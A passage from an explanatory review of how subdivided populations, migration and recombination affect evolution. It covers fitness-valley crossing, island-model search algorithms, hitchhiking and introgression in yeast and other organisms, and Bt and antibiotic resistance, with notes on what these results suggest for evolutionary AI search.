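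In the simulations, an isolated subpopulation needed about 328,000 generations to cross, and the undivided population needed about 174,000. The isolated subpopulation took 1.9 times as long, but there were seven subpopulations, so the greatest possible speedup was about 3.7-fold (7/1.9). With the best migration rate, the final genotype took over all seven subpopulations in about 50,000 generations, 3.47 times faster than in the undivided population.

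### The window of migration rates

To come close to the greatest possible gain, migration has to be neither too frequent nor too rare. A subpopulation that consists of intermediates receives Nm migrants per generation, nearly all of the starting genotype. Each has a chance of about δ of taking the subpopulation back. Meanwhile, the final genotype arises and takes over at a rate of about NU(s + δ). It usually gets there first if

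m < U(1 + s/δ)

The final genotype must also reach every other subpopulation in less time than the champion needed to cross. For a strong final advantage and many subpopulations, this gives approximately

m > 2UpD ln D / s

In the example, the more exact formulas of Bitbol and Schwab give a lower limit of about one migrant per subpopulation every 3,400 generations and an upper limit of one every nine. The population crossed the valley fastest at around one migrant every 180 generations, near the middle of this range on a logarithmic scale. Migration rates outside the range still gave smaller gains. Very frequent migration makes the subpopulations behave like one undivided population, while without migration the trait cannot take over the whole population until the slowest subpopulation has crossed on its own.

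If the total size stays fixed, dividing a population into more subpopulations increases the possible gain but narrows the window. When Bitbol and Schwab split the example population into 125 parts, the window disappeared. At the best migration rate for each number of subpopulations, the crossing time levelled off as the number grew instead of rising again, so several quite different arrangements did almost equally well. At a fixed migration rate, an intermediate number of subpopulations was best.

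When the undivided population tunnels, the gain is largest at a valley depth of δ ≈ 1.6/N. It vanishes in much deeper valleys because even the small subpopulations then have to tunnel. A large relative gain can be useless in practice. For 100 subpopulations of 50,000 *E. coli* each and s = 0.01, Bitbol and Schwab calculate a gain of up to about 290-fold. But even with a harmless intermediate, the fastest subpopulation would need 130 million cell divisions, compared with 2.4 billion for the undivided population. Both would take far longer than a laboratory experiment.

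In another version of the model, one large population exchanges members with several small satellites. With suitable migration, the large population crosses about as soon as the fastest satellite does. A developer could use the same arrangement to keep most of a population together while a few small groups explore.

### Proofs for search algorithms

Computer scientists have proved similar results for island algorithms, and the simplest case involves a single irreversible decision. Lässig and Sudholt studied a search for a route that uses every edge of a graph exactly once. The graph is two equal loops that share one point. The search builds a route by adding edges at either end. When the route first reaches the shared point, it can continue into the other loop or close the loop it is in.

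As Sudholt explains, the search makes the wrong choice with probability 1/3. For a graph with k edges, it needs about k³ generations after a correct choice but about k⁴ after a wrong one, because the closed route has to rotate by random steps until its ends return to the shared point. If islands stay isolated for at least k³ generations, their choices are independent. With 1,000 edges and seven islands, the chance that all of them choose wrongly is 1 in 2,187. If migration is too frequent, the first choice made on any island may spread to all the others, and the average time returns to nearly k⁴ even with many islands. Islands that never exchange members do just as well, so the benefit here comes entirely from isolation.

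A search that faces a series of such decisions needs both isolation and migration. Lässig and Sudholt constructed a function called LOLZ, which scores strings of zeros and ones divided into blocks. The score depends on how many identical digits in a row start a block. Runs of ones and runs of zeros score equally well at first, but a run of zeros stops adding to the score at a length z, while a run of ones can fill the block, after which the next block begins to count. To escape a run of z zeros, the search must change all of them to ones in one step.

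For example, suppose blocks have eight digits and z = 3. A string whose first two blocks are all ones and whose third block starts with five zeros scores 8 + 8 + 3 = 19. It can improve only if the first three zeros of the third block all change to ones at once.

A single search has about an even chance of getting each block right, so it gets all b blocks right with a probability of about 2^(−b). A well-mixed population does no better, provided it is not too large, because drift leads all its members to the same option in each block. Isolated islands do not help much either, since each one has to get every block right by itself. Lässig and Sudholt prove that both approaches need exponential time with high probability, whereas islands with suitable migration need at most about n² generations for a string of length n.

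The successful algorithm alternates between isolation and copying. The islands choose independently in each new block, and about half of them get stuck. Migration then overwrites the stuck islands with copies from successful ones. If migration happens while the runs of zeros still earn points, a wrong choice can overwrite a right one with the same score. The network also needs enough links for any small group of successful islands to reach more than twice as many others, which makes up for the half lost in each block.

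Copying also gives many islands the same digits in blocks that do not yet count, so they might all make the same mistake later. But during isolation, random mutations scramble those digits separately on each island, which makes the islands' next choices nearly independent again. The proof therefore depends on continued random mutation as well as well-timed migration.

### Why a ring can beat full connection

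In LOLZ, full connection works as long as migration happens at the right moments. *Ring Migration Topology Helps Bypassing Local Optima* (Frahnow and Kötzing, 2018) gives a problem in which slow spread is itself an advantage. Its FORK function scores a string of n digits by the number of ones it contains, with two exceptions. The string whose only zeros are its first r digits scores n + 1, which makes it a trap. The string whose only zeros are its last r digits scores n + 2 and is the optimum.

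A search quickly climbs to the string of all ones, which scores n. From there it has to change the right r digits in one step to reach either exception, so each takes about n^r attempts to find. The search is equally likely to find the trap or the optimum first. The optimum differs from the trap in 2r digits, so a trapped search needs about n^(2r) further attempts to reach it.

The table gives the order of growth in the number of evaluations when the migration frequency and number of islands are chosen well. For the two island models, the total includes evaluations on all islands until every island has the optimum. The last column omits constant factors.

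| Search | Evaluations | For n = 100 and r = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Single search | n^(2r) | 100,000,000 |
| Islands, all-to-all | n^(1.5r) | 1,000,000 |
| Islands, ring | at most n^r (log n)² | 10,000 times a logarithmic factor |

Under all-to-all exchange, the first island to fall into the trap can pull in all the others at the next migration. In a ring, the trap spreads only to immediate neighbours at each migration, so islands farther away can keep searching from the string of all ones. Once one of them finds the optimum, the optimum's higher score lets it displace the trap on every island. No method that learns about the function only by scoring candidates can beat the ring by more than the logarithmic factor.

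The ring has an advantage only if every island must succeed. If one success is enough, a modest number of completely isolated islands also needs only about n^r evaluations in total. Frahnow and Kötzing use the stricter requirement because a real search may face many forks in a row, and islands that fail at one fork cannot help at the next. They leave the proof for a series of forks to future work.

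LOLZ and FORK were designed to show these effects, so the proofs establish that partial isolation can make an enormous difference, but not how often it does in practice. Some of the conditions are also hard to meet. The migration interval for LOLZ has to match the length of the blocks, which a developer would not normally know. The guarantee also limits the number of blocks to n^(1/6)/16, where n is the length of the string, so even a single block requires a string of at least about 17 million digits.

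### Evidence from bacteria and measured landscapes

Small populations can also find better solutions without crossing a valley, by climbing different slopes. Rozen, Habets and colleagues (2008), in *Heterogeneous Adaptive Trajectories of Small Populations on Complex Fitness Landscapes*, tested this with *E. coli*. They grew small populations and populations 50 times larger for 500 generations, either in a medium with only glucose or in a nutrient broth with many carbon sources. They expected the broth to offer several ways of adapting, and therefore several peaks.

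The large populations gained more fitness in the simple medium (p = 0.006), while the small ones gained more in the broth (p = 0.0015). Rozen and colleagues followed 12 of the small populations in the broth over time. Three of them ended up fitter than the best large population, although they had gained less than the other nine after 100 generations. Rozen and colleagues conclude that large populations reliably adopt the mutations with the largest immediate benefit, which may lead them to a lower fitness peak. Some small populations miss those mutations, start with weaker ones and eventually reach a higher peak.

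The experiment had no migration, but the timing suggests how exchange could have done harm. Copying the fittest populations over the least fit at generation 100 could well have eliminated the eventual winners. The link to multiple peaks is less certain. Rozen and colleagues inferred the shape of the landscape from the medium, and acknowledge that some populations may have specialised in different nutrients. Their computer simulations, without such specialisation, produced the same advantage for some small populations on rugged landscapes and none on smooth ones.

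Nahum and colleagues (2014) found a similar pattern in bacteria. In *How the tortoise beats the hare*, they report that spatially structured populations adapted more slowly at first but adapted further in the end, and they take this as a sign of a rugged landscape. Bitbol and Schwab cite this work as evidence that subdivision can help, but they describe the experimental record as mixed, also citing a yeast experiment by Kryazhimskiy, Rice and Desai in which subdivision slowed adaptation.

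Structure can also change the route a population takes. *Epistatic hotspots organize antibody fitness landscape and boost evolvability* (2025) analysed an antibody landscape in which well-mixed populations that reached the highest peak mostly bypassed the lower ones. When migration was limited, the most successful paths led first to a lower peak and then away from it. Those paths often failed in well-mixed populations, but structured populations could often still take the routes that bypassed the lower peaks.

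How much a small population gains depends strongly on the landscape. In simulations in *The impact of population size on the evolution of asexual microbes*, populations of intermediate size reached higher peaks than large ones on rugged landscapes, but this advantage disappeared as the landscape became smoother. *Impact of population size on early adaptation in rugged fitness landscapes* (2023) examined eight landscapes based on laboratory measurements. The average height that populations reached generally rose with their size, and was clearly greatest at an intermediate size on only two of the eight. These averages describe single populations, but a divided population can do well even if most of its parts do badly, as long as one part finds a higher peak and migration spreads the result.

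## How useful and harmful traits travel together

The system copies whole members, and a member's score reflects all its traits together, so variants do not spread independently as they did in the calculations so far. If a program has a routine that raises its score by 8% and a flaw that lowers it by 3%, it still scores about 5% higher than it would with neither, and the flaw spreads along with the routine. A flaw that does not affect the score spreads just as easily.

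Biologists use the term hitchhiking for the spread of a neutral or harmful trait because members inherit it together with a useful one. According to the review *Microbial Experimental Evolution*, a harmful mutation can take over if the mutations around it make the genome beneficial on balance. Hitchhiking depends on linkage, the tendency of two traits to pass to offspring together.

### How recombination breaks the tie

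The recombination rate, r, is the chance that recombination separates two traits in one generation. It ranges from 0 for traits that always travel together to 0.5 for traits that offspring inherit independently. If every partner lacks the passenger, the chance that a lineage still has it after t generations is

(1 − r)^t

If a harmful trait has a chance r of being separated from a useful one in each generation, about 35% of lineages still carry both after ten generations at r = 0.1, compared with only 0.1% at r = 0.5. Copying a whole member always keeps the two traits together, so r = 0. The value of r can also differ between traits in the same system. In Xu and colleagues' method, traits stored in the weights always stay together, but each setting is separated from the donor's weights half the time.

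Recombination between two carriers can't remove the passenger, because both parents have it. Recombination therefore separates the passenger from the useful trait mainly in the first half of a sweep, while most partners still lack the passenger. Faster selection shortens this period, so more passengers spread with the useful trait. In a population of 1,000 with a selective advantage of s = 0.1, the first half lasts about 70 generations, and a neutral passenger with a recombination rate of r = 0.01 remains attached in about half of the final population. With s = 1, the first half lasts only about ten generations, and about 90% keep the passenger.

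Dividing the population gives recombination more time to separate a useful trait from its passenger, because nearly all of a carrier's potential partners lack the passenger each time it enters a new subpopulation. In the ring of eight subpopulations with m = 0.01, a lineage that reaches the last one spends about 24 generations as a rare type in each of the first seven and about 70 in the last, nearly 240 in all. With r = 0.01, only about 9% of the carriers there would still have the passenger. This requires migrants to recombine with local members. If the system copies whole members instead, the passenger reaches every subpopulation along with the useful trait.

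### Joining good variants that arose apart

Recombination can also relieve clonal interference by combining good variants that would otherwise compete. Fisher in 1930 and Hermann Muller in 1932 argued that this is a main advantage of sex.

Suppose that 10% of a population of 8,000 have only variant A, another 10% have only variant B, and each variant arises by mutation once in 100,000 copies. If members reproduce only by copying themselves, a member with both variants appears about once in 60 generations, and its line may still die out by chance. If random pairs of parents instead produce the next generation, and A and B are unlinked, an A carrier meets a B carrier in 2% of pairs. A quarter of those pairs' offspring have both variants, which is about 40 members in a single generation. Recombination also keeps separating the two variants, but selection can now act on many copies of the combination.

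Recombination can also rescue a good variant that arose in an otherwise poor member, an effect biologists call "the ruby in the rubbish". *Sex enhances adaptation by unlinking beneficial from detrimental mutations* infers from earlier work that joining good mutations probably matters more than removing bad ones, but leaves the question open.

### Sex and hitchhiking in yeast

McDonald, Rice and Desai (2016), in *Sex speeds adaptation by altering the dynamics of molecular evolution*, tracked both processes in the genome. They evolved six sexual and twelve asexual populations of baker's yeast for about 1,000 generations, each with an effective size of about 100,000 cells. All the populations reproduced by copying, but the sexual ones also mated and recombined every 90 generations. The sexual populations adapted significantly faster (p < 0.001).

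Sequencing four populations of each kind showed why. In the asexual populations, 143 of the 183 mutations that became common enough to detect took over, meaning they reached a frequency above 80% by the end, compared with only 27 of 167 in the sexual populations. The clearest sign of hitchhiking comes from mutations that leave the encoded protein unchanged, and so usually have little effect on fitness. In the asexual populations, 20 of 27 such mutations took over, almost the same proportion as among mutations that change a protein, while none of the 22 in the sexual populations did.

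McDonald and colleagues also measured the fitness effects of individual mutations. In the asexual populations, mutations rose and fell in groups. Every group that took over contained at least one beneficial mutation, but some also contained significantly harmful ones. In the sexual populations, most mutations moved independently, and no mutation that took over proved harmful in the population where it spread.

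In one control, McDonald and colleagues mixed pairs of asexual subpopulations every 90 generations and then divided them again, so that whole cells moved between subpopulations without recombining. These populations did not adapt measurably faster than unmixed ones (p = 0.8), whereas recombination did speed adaptation. With only six mixed pairs, though, the experiment could have missed a small effect.

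It is less certain how much harm hitchhikers usually do. Buskirk and colleagues tested 116 hitchhiking mutations from asexual yeast and found that only about 3% significantly lowered fitness, while about 80% were neutral. *Spontaneous single-nucleotide substitutions and microsatellite mutations have distinct distributions of fitness effects* offers a way to reconcile this with the harm seen in other experiments. It estimates that about 88% of mutations are harmful but lower growth by less than 1%, which is too little for common tests to detect in a single mutation. Their combined harm can still be significant, so a screen that tests each hitchhiker separately could miss it.

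Hitchhiking can also spread a trait that affects how a population evolves. Raynes, Gazzara and Sniegowski (2011), in *Mutator dynamics in sexual and asexual experimental populations of yeast*, followed a "mutator", a gene variant that raises the mutation rate. Most of the extra mutations are harmful, but the variant can spread along with the few that help. It became more common in every asexual population of diploid yeast, whose cells have two copies of each gene, and nearly took over some of them within 150 generations. It declined in every sexual diploid population. But it also declined in asexual haploid populations, whose cells have one copy of each gene, so a lack of recombination does not guarantee that a hitchhiking trait will spread.

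### A useful gene with harmful neighbours

Genes that spread because they are inherited along with a useful one matter more when subpopulations have adapted to different conditions, because a migrant may then bring one useful gene and many that are harmful in the new conditions. Biologists call the lasting transfer of genes from one population into another introgression.

*Adaptive gene introgression after secondary contact* (Uecker, Setter and Hermisson, 2014) models a single hybrid that enters a large population with one useful foreign gene and several harmful ones. Its descendants mate with local members and can lose the harmful genes through recombination. In this model, a gene with an 8% advantage has an 8% chance of becoming established if no harmful genes accompany it. The table applies the paper's equation to the same gene when one harmful gene accompanies it.

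| Recombination rate | Companion costs 5% | Companion costs 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (whole copying) | 3.0% | 0% |
| 0.01 | 4.0% | 1.7% |
| 0.1 | 6.0% | 4.7% |
| 0.5 (unlinked) | 7.3% | 6.7% |

When a member is copied whole, selection acts on the net effect of its genes, so a useful gene cannot spread if the genes copied with it do more harm than it does good. Even a little recombination makes it possible for the useful gene to spread. Unlinked harmful genes do less damage because mating with local members halves their combined effect on average each generation. If they initially reduce fitness by a total of S, the reductions add up to about S + S/2 + S/4 + … = 2S over the generations, and the useful gene's chance of becoming established falls by a fraction of roughly 2S. Whether the harm comes from one gene or many makes almost no difference.

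When harmful genes sit close to the useful one on both sides, the chance can fall to between one in a million and one in a hundred million. Uecker and colleagues argue that even such a small chance can matter if migrants keep arriving. By comparison, they estimate a chance of about one in ten billion that a given member acquires one specific mutation with a 1% advantage and that the mutation then takes over.

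Once the useful gene has established itself, the harmful one can still take over with it if the pair's net advantage exceeds r and no lineage with only the useful gene becomes established during the sweep. Large populations produce more recombinants, so they lose the harmful gene more reliably. For a benefit of 1.2%, a cost of 0.2% and r = 0.003, the harmful gene takes over in about 53% of successful sweeps in a population of 500. In a population of 10,000, the chance is far below one in a thousand. A small subpopulation is therefore more likely than a large one to keep the harmful gene, at least until later exchange gives recombination another chance to separate the two.

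The model has a notable limit. It assumes that a harmful gene costs the same whatever other genes a member has.

### Foreign ancestry without a useful gene

Foreign genes can spread even when none of them is a new improvement. Kim, Huber and Lohmueller (2018), in *Deleterious variation shapes the genomic landscape of introgression*, simulated two subpopulations in which all mutations were harmful or neutral. The subpopulations stayed apart for 20,000 generations, and then a single generation of migration replaced 5% of the recipient's ancestry with the donor's. Harmful mutations built up faster in small subpopulations, where chance more easily outweighs weak selection.

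In the simplest version, a harmful gene does half its damage in members with one copy and all of it in members with two. If donor and recipient carried the same burden of harmful mutations, the donor's share stayed at 5% on average. It fell if the donor's burden was heavier and rose if it was lighter, reaching 75% in the most favourable case. That case required very little recombination, so the donor's genes stayed together and selection acted on their combined effect. At the highest recombination rate, the share stayed near 5% because recombination scattered the genes too quickly for selection to act on them together.

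The pattern changed when harmful mutations were recessive, meaning they do damage only in members with two copies. Offspring of the two subpopulations then had working copies that masked most of the harmful mutations from each parent. The donor's share initially rose in every scenario, even when the donor carried more harmful mutations. A copied program or network has no second set of genes to mask its flaws, so the version without recessive mutations is probably the better guide to AI search that copies whole programs or networks.

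Kim and colleagues warn biologists not to treat a high share of foreign ancestry as proof that it brought a useful gene. The same caution applies when a lineage spreads after migration in an AI system, because it may have brought a new solution or may just have had fewer flaws than the local members.

### Migration load and the loss of specialisation

Gene flow can supply a population with advantageous variants or erode its fit to local conditions, as *Adaptive Divergence under Gene Flow along an Environmental Gradient* points out. A simple balance shows how large the second effect is. Suppose that all migrants have a variant that suits their old home but has a disadvantage s in the new one. Let q be the share of the new subpopulation that has this variant. Each generation, migration raises q by about m(1 − q) and selection lowers it by about sq(1 − q). The two cancel when

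q = m/s

With a migration rate m of 0.01 and a selection coefficient s of 0.1, the fraction q of the subpopulation that has the locally unfit variant is about 10%. The migration load, which is the average loss of fitness, is q times s, or 1%. This equals m for any s greater than m, because a more harmful variant stays proportionally rarer. If m exceeds s, migration brings in the unfit variant faster than selection removes it, and the locally fit variant disappears.

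An existing specialisation can survive a rate of migration that would have stopped it from evolving. *The importance of selection in the evolution of blindness in cavefish* models a cave population that receives mostly sighted migrants at a migration rate of m = 0.01, with a recessive gene for blindness that is useful in the cave. With a selection coefficient of s = 0.3, blindness becomes almost universal whatever the gene's starting frequency. With somewhat weaker selection, the result depends on that frequency, because selection hardly acts on a recessive gene while it is rare.

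Specialisation usually depends on many genes, and then its loss can be sudden. Sachdeva (2022), in *Reproductive isolation via polygenic local adaptation in sub-divided populations*, models an island whose migrants each carry L locally unfit variants, each with disadvantage s. Selection removes many of these together, while they are still in the migrant or its recent descendants. Since the burden halves with each generation of mating, as in the introgression model, the total cost to a migrant's lineage is about 2Ls. The effective migration rate, meaning the rate that would have the same effect if each variant arrived alone, falls to about

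m × e^(−2Ls)

This protection lasts only while migrants and local members differ. As unfit variants accumulate on the island, locals become more like migrants, so selection against migrants weakens and the effective migration rate rises. Sachdeva finds that local adaptation declines only mildly as migration increases, then collapses beyond a critical rate.

A single gene with s = 0.01 would lose its local variant at a migration rate of m = 0.01. A set of 200 such genes would lose theirs together at about m = 0.05, according to a rough calculation from the formula that ignores chance. Just below that rate, unfit variants make up only about 25% of the island's gene copies. A developer who raised the migration rate in small steps might therefore see a modest decline and then lose the specialists altogether at the next step.

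Strong selection can preserve differences between subpopulations despite heavy exchange. Bendixsen, Gilchrist and colleagues (2025), in *Reproductive Isolation due to Divergent Ecological Selection*, cite experiments in which yeast populations became ecologically distinct under high gene flow. An AI system can also avoid much of the harm from poorly suited migrants by testing each one on the receiving subpopulation's own score and admitting it only if it beats a local member. The harm returns if the system chooses migrants by the donor subpopulation's score alone and replaces local members with their copies without a new test.

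### Parts that fail together

Recombination between specialised subpopulations can also produce offspring that work poorly even though each parent works well, a problem known as hybrid incompatibility.

The standard explanation for hybrid failure starts with two subpopulations that both have parts a and b. One replaces a with A, and the other replaces b with B. Selection has tested A with b and a with B, but never A with B, so a hybrid may fail even though neither subpopulation passed through a bad combination. Ten changes in each subpopulation create 100 untested pairs, and twenty in each create 400. The same could happen in program search if one group changed a function to return metres instead of feet while another group wrote new code that expects feet.

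Hybrids can also fail just because they suit neither parent's conditions, like the conspicuous mixed forms of the burnet moth. *Divergent adaptation promotes reproductive isolation among experimental populations* cites a yeast experiment in which adaptation to different conditions produced both this problem and incompatible parts. The two problems would call for different remedies in AI search, because a hybrid that suits neither parent's task might still do well on a third, while one with incompatible parts fails on every task.

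Bendixsen and colleagues measured how fast incompatibility builds up. They evolved yeast for up to 1,000 generations in salt, in ethanol or in one of two concentrations of lithium acetate, crossed the populations at intervals and counted how many of the hybrids' spores could grow. In crosses between salt and the other conditions, about 89% of spores grew after 100 generations of separate evolution and about 66% after 500. Most crosses between populations from the same condition remained more compatible, but crosses within the stronger lithium acetate declined about as much as crosses between it and salt, so different conditions are not the only possible cause.

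The mechanism is also uncertain. In most cases, the hybrids' descendants had nearly twice as many large DNA rearrangements as the parents after one round of recombination. Bendixsen and colleagues suspect errors in pairing and separating chromosomes, which would have no close counterpart in programs or networks. The experiment is stronger evidence that separately evolved genomes can become hard to combine than it is that particular pairs of genes are incompatible.

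More direct evidence shows that a part's value can depend on the rest of the genome. In one of McDonald and colleagues' sexual yeast populations, a mutation in the gene MET2 took over. The mutation was harmful in the ancestor but beneficial in an evolved cell from that population. So a part that looks harmful in one subpopulation may be useful in another.

### A prediction for copying and combining

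If the same principles hold in AI search, copying whole members should spread nearly every trait of each winning lineage, including flaws that the score does not measure, while useful traits from rival lineages disappear. Combining parts of members, for example by merging network weights, should spread fewer unneeded traits and more often bring together good traits from different lineages. But offspring of subpopulations that have been separated for a long time should fail more often.

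A developer could test this by planting a harmless marker in one member and running the same search with each kind of exchange. After ten rounds of recombination at r = 0.1 with partners that lack the marker, about 35% of the winning lineages should still have it. With whole copying, all of them should still have it unless later edits remove it.

The prediction may fail for neural networks because it assumes that recombination can separate the parts that produce each trait, and a trait may depend on weights throughout the network. Even when traits can be separated, recombination hinders a harmful trait only if that trait spreads by being inherited with a useful one, not if it raises the score by itself.

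## What drug and pesticide resistance show about mixing and unwanted traits

Resistance to a drug or pesticide raises fitness by itself, so it can spread without being linked to another beneficial trait. It is also the best-studied case of selection for a trait that the people applying the pressure do not want. Mixing can make the problem worse. Carrière, Brown and colleagues point out in *Governing evolution* (2019) that resistance that evolves on one farm can spread to others, so a careless farmer uses up the susceptibility that all of them rely on. Yet the main method for slowing resistance in insects also depends on mixing. The effect of mixing depends on whether the incoming members were under the same pressure, whether resistance lowers fitness without that pressure, and how fast members move.

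### How a refuge dilutes resistance

Since 1996, farmers have grown Bt crops, mainly corn, cotton and soybeans. These plants carry genes from the bacterium *Bacillus thuringiensis* and produce proteins that kill certain insects. Several countries require growers to plant part of their land with non-Bt crops as a refuge where susceptible insects survive and breed.

A refuge works best when resistance is recessive, so that only insects with two copies of the resistance gene survive on the Bt crop. These insects are extremely rare at first, and most of them mate with the far more numerous insects from the refuge. Their offspring then inherit only one copy and die if they feed on the crop.

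Suppose one billion larvae feed on a region's cotton, a tenth of which is refuge, and one gene copy in 1,000 is resistant. About 1,000 larvae then have two resistant copies and two million have one. If only larvae with two copies survive on the Bt cotton, 900 moths emerge there, compared with 100 million from the refuge. The resistant share of all gene copies rises from 0.1% to just 0.1009%. Without a refuge, only the 1,000 larvae with two copies would survive, and the whole next generation would be resistant.

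If 26% of the larvae with one resistant copy also survive on Bt cotton, about 470,000 more moths with a resistant copy emerge there. The resistant share more than triples in one generation, to 0.33%.

More generally, let f be the refuge's share of the crop and q the resistant share of gene copies. Let h be the dominance of resistance, which is 0 if one copy gives no protection and 1 if it protects as well as two. While resistance is rare, its selection coefficient is about

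s ≈ (h + q)(1 − f)/f

With a 10% refuge, s starts at 0.009 when h = 0 and grows only as resistance becomes common, but when h = 0.26, s is about 2.3 from the start.

Carrière and Tabashnik (2023), in *Fitness Costs and Incomplete Resistance Associated with Delayed Evolution of Practical Resistance*, simulated how many generations resistance takes to rise from 0.1% to more than 50% of gene copies. These are their results for resistance that has no cost and protects insects fully.

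| Refuge | Recessive (h = 0) | Partly dominant (h = 0.26) |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 70 | 5 |
| 10% | 129 | 7 |
| 20% | 270 | 10 |

Partly dominant resistance still took only 61 generations with a 70% refuge, fewer than recessive resistance took with a refuge of 5%.

### Dose, distance and cost

The dominance of resistance generally falls as the concentration of toxin rises, so a plant that produces enough toxin to kill insects that carry only one resistant copy of the gene makes resistance recessive in practice. In *Bt Plant-Incorporated Protectants* (2001), the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) lists the strategy's other assumptions: a single gene controls resistance, the resistant version is rare at first, and resistant and susceptible adults mate extensively at random.

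Real Bt crops often fail to deliver the intended dose. According to DTN Progressive Farmer's *Bt Battle Strategy* (2019), the EPA told an advisory panel that most Bt traits had gained approval on the assumption that they killed 99.99% of exposed insects. That assumption was false for most caterpillar pests other than stalk borers.

Random mating also requires nearby refuges. For the pink bollworm, a cotton pest, *A Primer for Using Transgenic Insecticidal Cotton in Developing Countries* reports that refuges within 0.75 km of Bt cotton consistently supplied moths. Mixing the plants more finely does not always help. EPA (2018) lists blends of Bt and ordinary seed among the causes of faster resistance in pests that feed on corn ears in the southern US.

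A refuge can slow the spread of resistance, but it can reverse it only if resistant insects do worse than susceptible ones where there is no toxin. Carrière and Tabashnik reviewed 66 studies of this disadvantage in nine pest species. The average disadvantage was 14% in cases with practical resistance, meaning resistance that evolved in the field and weakens pest control, and 30% in cases without it. The evidence for this difference is weak because it appears only after they exclude one species whose disadvantage they believe earlier experiments underestimated, and even then p = 0.054.

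The fitness penalty of resistance also has little effect when the refuge is small. In the simulations with a 5% refuge, raising the penalty from 14% to 30% delayed recessive resistance by less than 2%. But the penalty had a large effect in one case where the refuge was 70%, resistance was partly dominant, and resistant insects survived less than half as well on Bt plants as on ordinary ones. In that case, resistance spread in 133 generations without a penalty, but had not spread after 400 with a penalty of 30%.

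### What happened in the fields

*Global Patterns of Insect Resistance to Transgenic Bt Crops* (2023) reviews 73 cases from the first 25 years of these crops, each covering one pest's response to one toxin in one country. Practical resistance evolved in 26 cases, up from three in 2005. Another 17 showed early warnings of resistance, and 30 showed no loss of susceptibility. *Evaluating cross-resistance and synergy between Vip3Aa and Cry proteins from Bt* (Wang, Kerns and colleagues, 2026) reports at least 35 cases of practical resistance in eight countries by April 2026.

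*Molecular Genetic Basis of Lab- and Field-Selected Bt Resistance in Pink Bollworm* (Fabrick, Li and colleagues, 2023) reports that the pink bollworm stayed susceptible to Bt cotton in Arizona from 1996 to 2005, when ordinary cotton made up more than a quarter of the crop every year. An eradication campaign then replaced these refuges of ordinary cotton with sterile moths. A resistant survivor that mates with a sterile moth leaves no offspring. The campaign had released 11.4 billion sterile moths by 2014, according to *Global Patterns of Insect Resistance to Bt Crops* (Tabashnik, 2025). The US declared the pest eradicated from its cotton-growing areas in 2018.

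India required refuges of at least 20%, but growers did not comply. Researchers found resistance in insects collected in 2008, six years after legal planting began. By 2015, resistance to a newer cotton with two toxins was widespread.

China had no refuge rule, and resistance began to rise slightly between 2008 and 2010. Farmers then switched to hybrid seed because it was cheaper and yielded more. About a quarter of the resulting plants produced no toxin and so served as refuges, and the insects became susceptible again. Fabrick and colleagues cite modelling that attributes this recovery to the refuge plants together with the disadvantages of resistance. Resistance involves the same genes in all three countries, so they attribute the different outcomes to management, not to a lack of suitable mutations.

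Large refuges can hold back even a dominant trait that is already common. In *Refuges of conventional host plants counter dominant resistance of cotton bollworm*, Guan, Dai and colleagues (2023) tracked a dominant mutation (h = 0.79) in northern China. Its share rose from 0.1% in 2006 to 10% in 2016, and was still 10% in 2020. Meanwhile, the effective refuge had grown from an average of 66% to 85%, because farmers were planting much less cotton for economic reasons. A simulation that counted all ordinary host plants as refuge predicted a share of 13% for 2020. When it counted only ordinary cotton, the predicted share passed 75% by 2009. Insects with two copies of the mutation also had a 36% disadvantage on ordinary plants. The simulation cannot prove that the larger refuge stopped the rise, but Guan and colleagues found that changes in insecticide spraying did not explain it.

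For cotton with one toxin, Australia required a 70% refuge and its bollworms stayed susceptible, while the US allowed refuges as small as 4% and had resistance in a related bollworm by 2002. The species and farming systems differ, so refuge size may not be the only reason. A grower who plants a refuge pays for it immediately, but the benefit comes later and is shared with the neighbours.

### Slow migration against resistant bacteria

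Bacteria reproduce by copying, so mating cannot dilute their resistance, but migration can still help remove it in some conditions. Hernández-Navarro, Distefano and colleagues (2026), in *Slow spatial migration can help eradicate cooperative antimicrobial resistance in time-varying environments*, simulated a 20 × 20 grid of subpopulations, with 200 runs for each combination of settings. The antibiotic enters every subpopulation. Resistant cells break it down, which reduces their growth by 10%. Once a subpopulation has 40 resistant cells, they protect the sensitive cells too.

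This protection keeps resistance rare. When there are more than 40 resistant cells, the drug is inactive and sensitive cells grow faster, because resistance slows growth. When there are fewer, the drug slows the sensitive cells by 25% and the resistant share rises. When conditions are good, a subpopulation may therefore hold 32,000 cells, of which only about 40 are resistant.

The environment then switches at random to harsh conditions that support only 80 cells per subpopulation. If the survivors are a random sample, they include 40 × 80/32,000 = 0.1 resistant cells on average. Each subpopulation then has about a 90% chance (e^(−0.1)) of losing all its resistant cells.

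With these settings, the simulated populations lost resistance fastest at a migration rate of about m = 0.0003. Between 90% and 95% of runs had eliminated it after 240 to 270 generations, whereas isolated subpopulations took more than 500. Isolated subpopulations take longer because resistant cells sometimes take over a whole subpopulation by chance during harsh periods, leaving no sensitive cells to replace them. A few migrants, most of them sensitive, can restart the competition, and a later collapse can remove the resistant minority.

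Fast migration has the opposite effect, because resistant cells return to cleared subpopulations before the next collapse and the two strains coexist. Hernández-Navarro and colleagues estimate the critical migration rate as the one at which resistant cells leave the other subpopulations as often as collapses clear subpopulations. This gives m ≈ 0.009 for the settings above. Across their examples, the best rates were between about 0.0001 and 0.001.

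The result depends on the environment changing, since migration helps resistance persist in constant conditions. The model leaves out new mutations and assumes that every subpopulation faces harsh conditions at the same time. Nobody has yet tested the mechanism in the laboratory.

### Mixing bacteria under the same drug

Batra, Tueffers and colleagues (2026), in *Resistance variation and bacterial interactions shape adaptation of a genetically diverse pathogen*, tested much faster mixing in *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*. They combined 12 strains and grew 96 populations for 15 days, with no drugs on the last day. Five treatments used gentamicin, piperacillin-tazobactam, or both (together or in turn), at doses that cut cell numbers by 99.9%, and a sixth used no drug.

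Each treatment had eight isolated populations and eight mixed ones. Every day, the researchers pooled the eight mixed populations and started all eight again from the pool. On average, seven eighths of each new population came from the other seven, so m was about 0.875. Every migrant had faced the same treatment as the cells it joined.

Mixed populations survived more often than isolated ones (p = 0.001) and adapted faster to piperacillin–tazobactam and to the two-drug combination. Strain diversity was higher with mixing (p < 0.001), but only until about day 11. Only four of the 12 strains remained at the end, and one usually dominated each population. Mixing also spread the same resistance mutations through all the populations in a treatment, while isolated populations evolved more varied ones.

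The survival result needs some caution. Eight populations that restart from one pool every day do not provide eight independent outcomes.

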